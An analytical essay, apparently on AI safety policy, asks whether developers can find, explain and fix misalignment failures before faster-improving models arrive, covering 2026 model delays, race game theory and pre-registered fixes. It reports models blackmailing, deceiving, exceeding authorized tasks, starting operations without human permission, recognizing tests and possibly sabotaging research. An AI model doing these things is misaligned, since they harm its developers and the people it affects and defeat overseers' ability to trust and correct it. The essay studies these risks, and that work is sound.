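A lesson that would carry over to stronger models is still useless if it comes too late. Developers have to find a failure, explain it, fix it and check the fix, and Anthropic's work on blackmail gives some idea of how long this takes. Anthropic observed the behaviour in Claude 4, which it released in May 2025. It then released Sonnet 4.5 with a narrower remedy, and in November released Opus 4.5, the first model with the broader one. This took about six months from the release of Claude 4, even though researchers had a ready-made test for the problem.

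Failures that nobody is looking for take longer, as with the January break-in that Anthropic disclosed only in September.

Models are meanwhile improving faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. If an advance that took eight months now takes four, a repair that takes six months will be ready after the next advance instead of before it.

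The estimate is limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because progress on well-specified tasks may not track the growth of danger. But METR had already warned that safety judgements go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, though they could not make them very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026.

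AI may speed up repairs as well. The agents that Chen and colleagues used could train a model with each new idea in about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress because public tests already existed for all ten failures. The same process would not have worked for a failure nobody had yet noticed, or one that appeared only when the model detected no monitoring. If AI speeds up the repair of familiar failures much more than the discovery of new ones, developers could fall behind on the failures that matter most while their track records improve.

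### The delays of autumn 2026

Developers can also give themselves more time. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI acted on this warning before the model reached the public, which it had failed to do with the warnings of May and June.

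GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, at most about two months after the news of the shelving. OpenAI may have found the cause quickly and removed it, or it may have trained the new model until it passed the tests. Someone looking only at the results could not tell which had happened.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

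That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. A large gap between the two is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so it can start the training in January with better methods than it had in November. The delay may still help Anthropic learn, but mainly through what staff do with it. Moving many people and computers to alignment for six weeks might fix a serious problem, but if staff mostly carry on as before, the delay adds only a few days in which to learn.

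Amodei also proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would interrupt the process that METR thought caused most of the acceleration. METR expects a full investigation of a serious incident to take weeks or months, so the wait could be long enough to find and explain a failure. Judging by the blackmail case, it would probably be too short to fix the failure and check the fix on another model. A wait that ended only when developers had shown that their fixes worked would be better for this purpose than a fixed one, but companies and regulators would have to agree on what counts as success.

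### Warning shots in a race

Developers may also learn the right lesson in time but not act on it because they fear falling behind. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot will not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it. Each competitor therefore expects the same harm whether it leads or follows, so the harm does not affect its choice between the two.

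In a simplified version, two companies are racing for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the leader can expect to lose 120 (80 per cent of 100, minus 20 per cent of 1,000) and the follower 200. Both would be better off if neither built the system, but each would still rather lead than follow. If a warning shot then convinces them that the chance is 40 per cent, the leader's expected loss rises to 340 and the follower's to 400, so leading is still better.

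The argument depends on each company believing that its rival will go ahead regardless. If one company's restraint would persuade the other to wait, or give it time to make its system safer, the harm no longer cancels out. Tan cites a 2025 paper in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that competitors can cooperate stably if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, when both sides can still hold back.

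The autumn's delays are some evidence against the strongest form of Tan's prediction, because OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed while competing with each other. But the delays lasted only weeks, and OpenAI soon released a stronger model. The leaders of several rival companies also supported Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, which suggests that they do not see the race as unchangeable, although a company gives up much less by supporting a general slowdown than by slowing down alone.

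*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives another reason why a racing company might respond. A misaligned model could sabotage its developer's own research, which would slow that company but not its rivals. Lawsuits, lost customers and stolen secrets also put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. A warning shot may therefore do more to restrain a company if it reveals a danger to the company itself than if it reveals a danger to everyone.

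Tan would use this deliberately, by making developers liable for the damage their systems do or by making the winner share its gains. In the simplified race, splitting the prize equally would remove any reason to hurry. Liability is harder to enforce, since no court could collect damages after the worst catastrophes. Tan argues that liability would still help deter those catastrophes, because lesser disasters would come from the same failure of alignment. Texas City is a reason to check first whether lesser and worst-case disasters do share a cause.

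### Registering fixes in advance

Published forecasts of how each new version will fail could show whether experience carries over in general. To test particular fixes, a company would give an outside body a list of its current models' known failures before training the next model. The list would state each failure's cause, its fix, and how often the company expected it to occur in the next model. Outsiders would write new tests and keep them secret until that model was ready. Some tests would use situations realistic enough that the model could not tell them from real use, and some would check for failures the company had not tried to fix.

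The results would distinguish between explanations that now look alike. If a failure stayed rare in obvious tests but returned in realistic ones, the model would probably have learned to recognize tests. If the targeted failures became rarer but related ones did not, the fixes would have been too narrow, as they were with Sonnet 4.5. A failure might also disappear for reasons unrelated to the fix, so where possible the company would train a smaller version of the new model without the fix.

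Outsiders could test the forensic methods in a similar way, using a proposal in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Researchers would prepare two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and the other by mistake, and investigators would try to tell which was which. If investigators could not tell them apart, their verdicts on real incidents would deserve little confidence.

The company would also record when it first saw each failure, explained it, fixed it and confirmed the fix on a new model. If it regularly confirmed fixes only after an even stronger model was in use, it would be learning too slowly, however good its fixes were.

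Such a record would build up slowly. If 18 of 20 registered fixes held in the next generation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 68 to 99 per cent. That would be encouraging for ordinary failures, which developers can repair again. But for a failure that nobody could repair, even a 99 per cent success rate would be too low to rely on without other safeguards.
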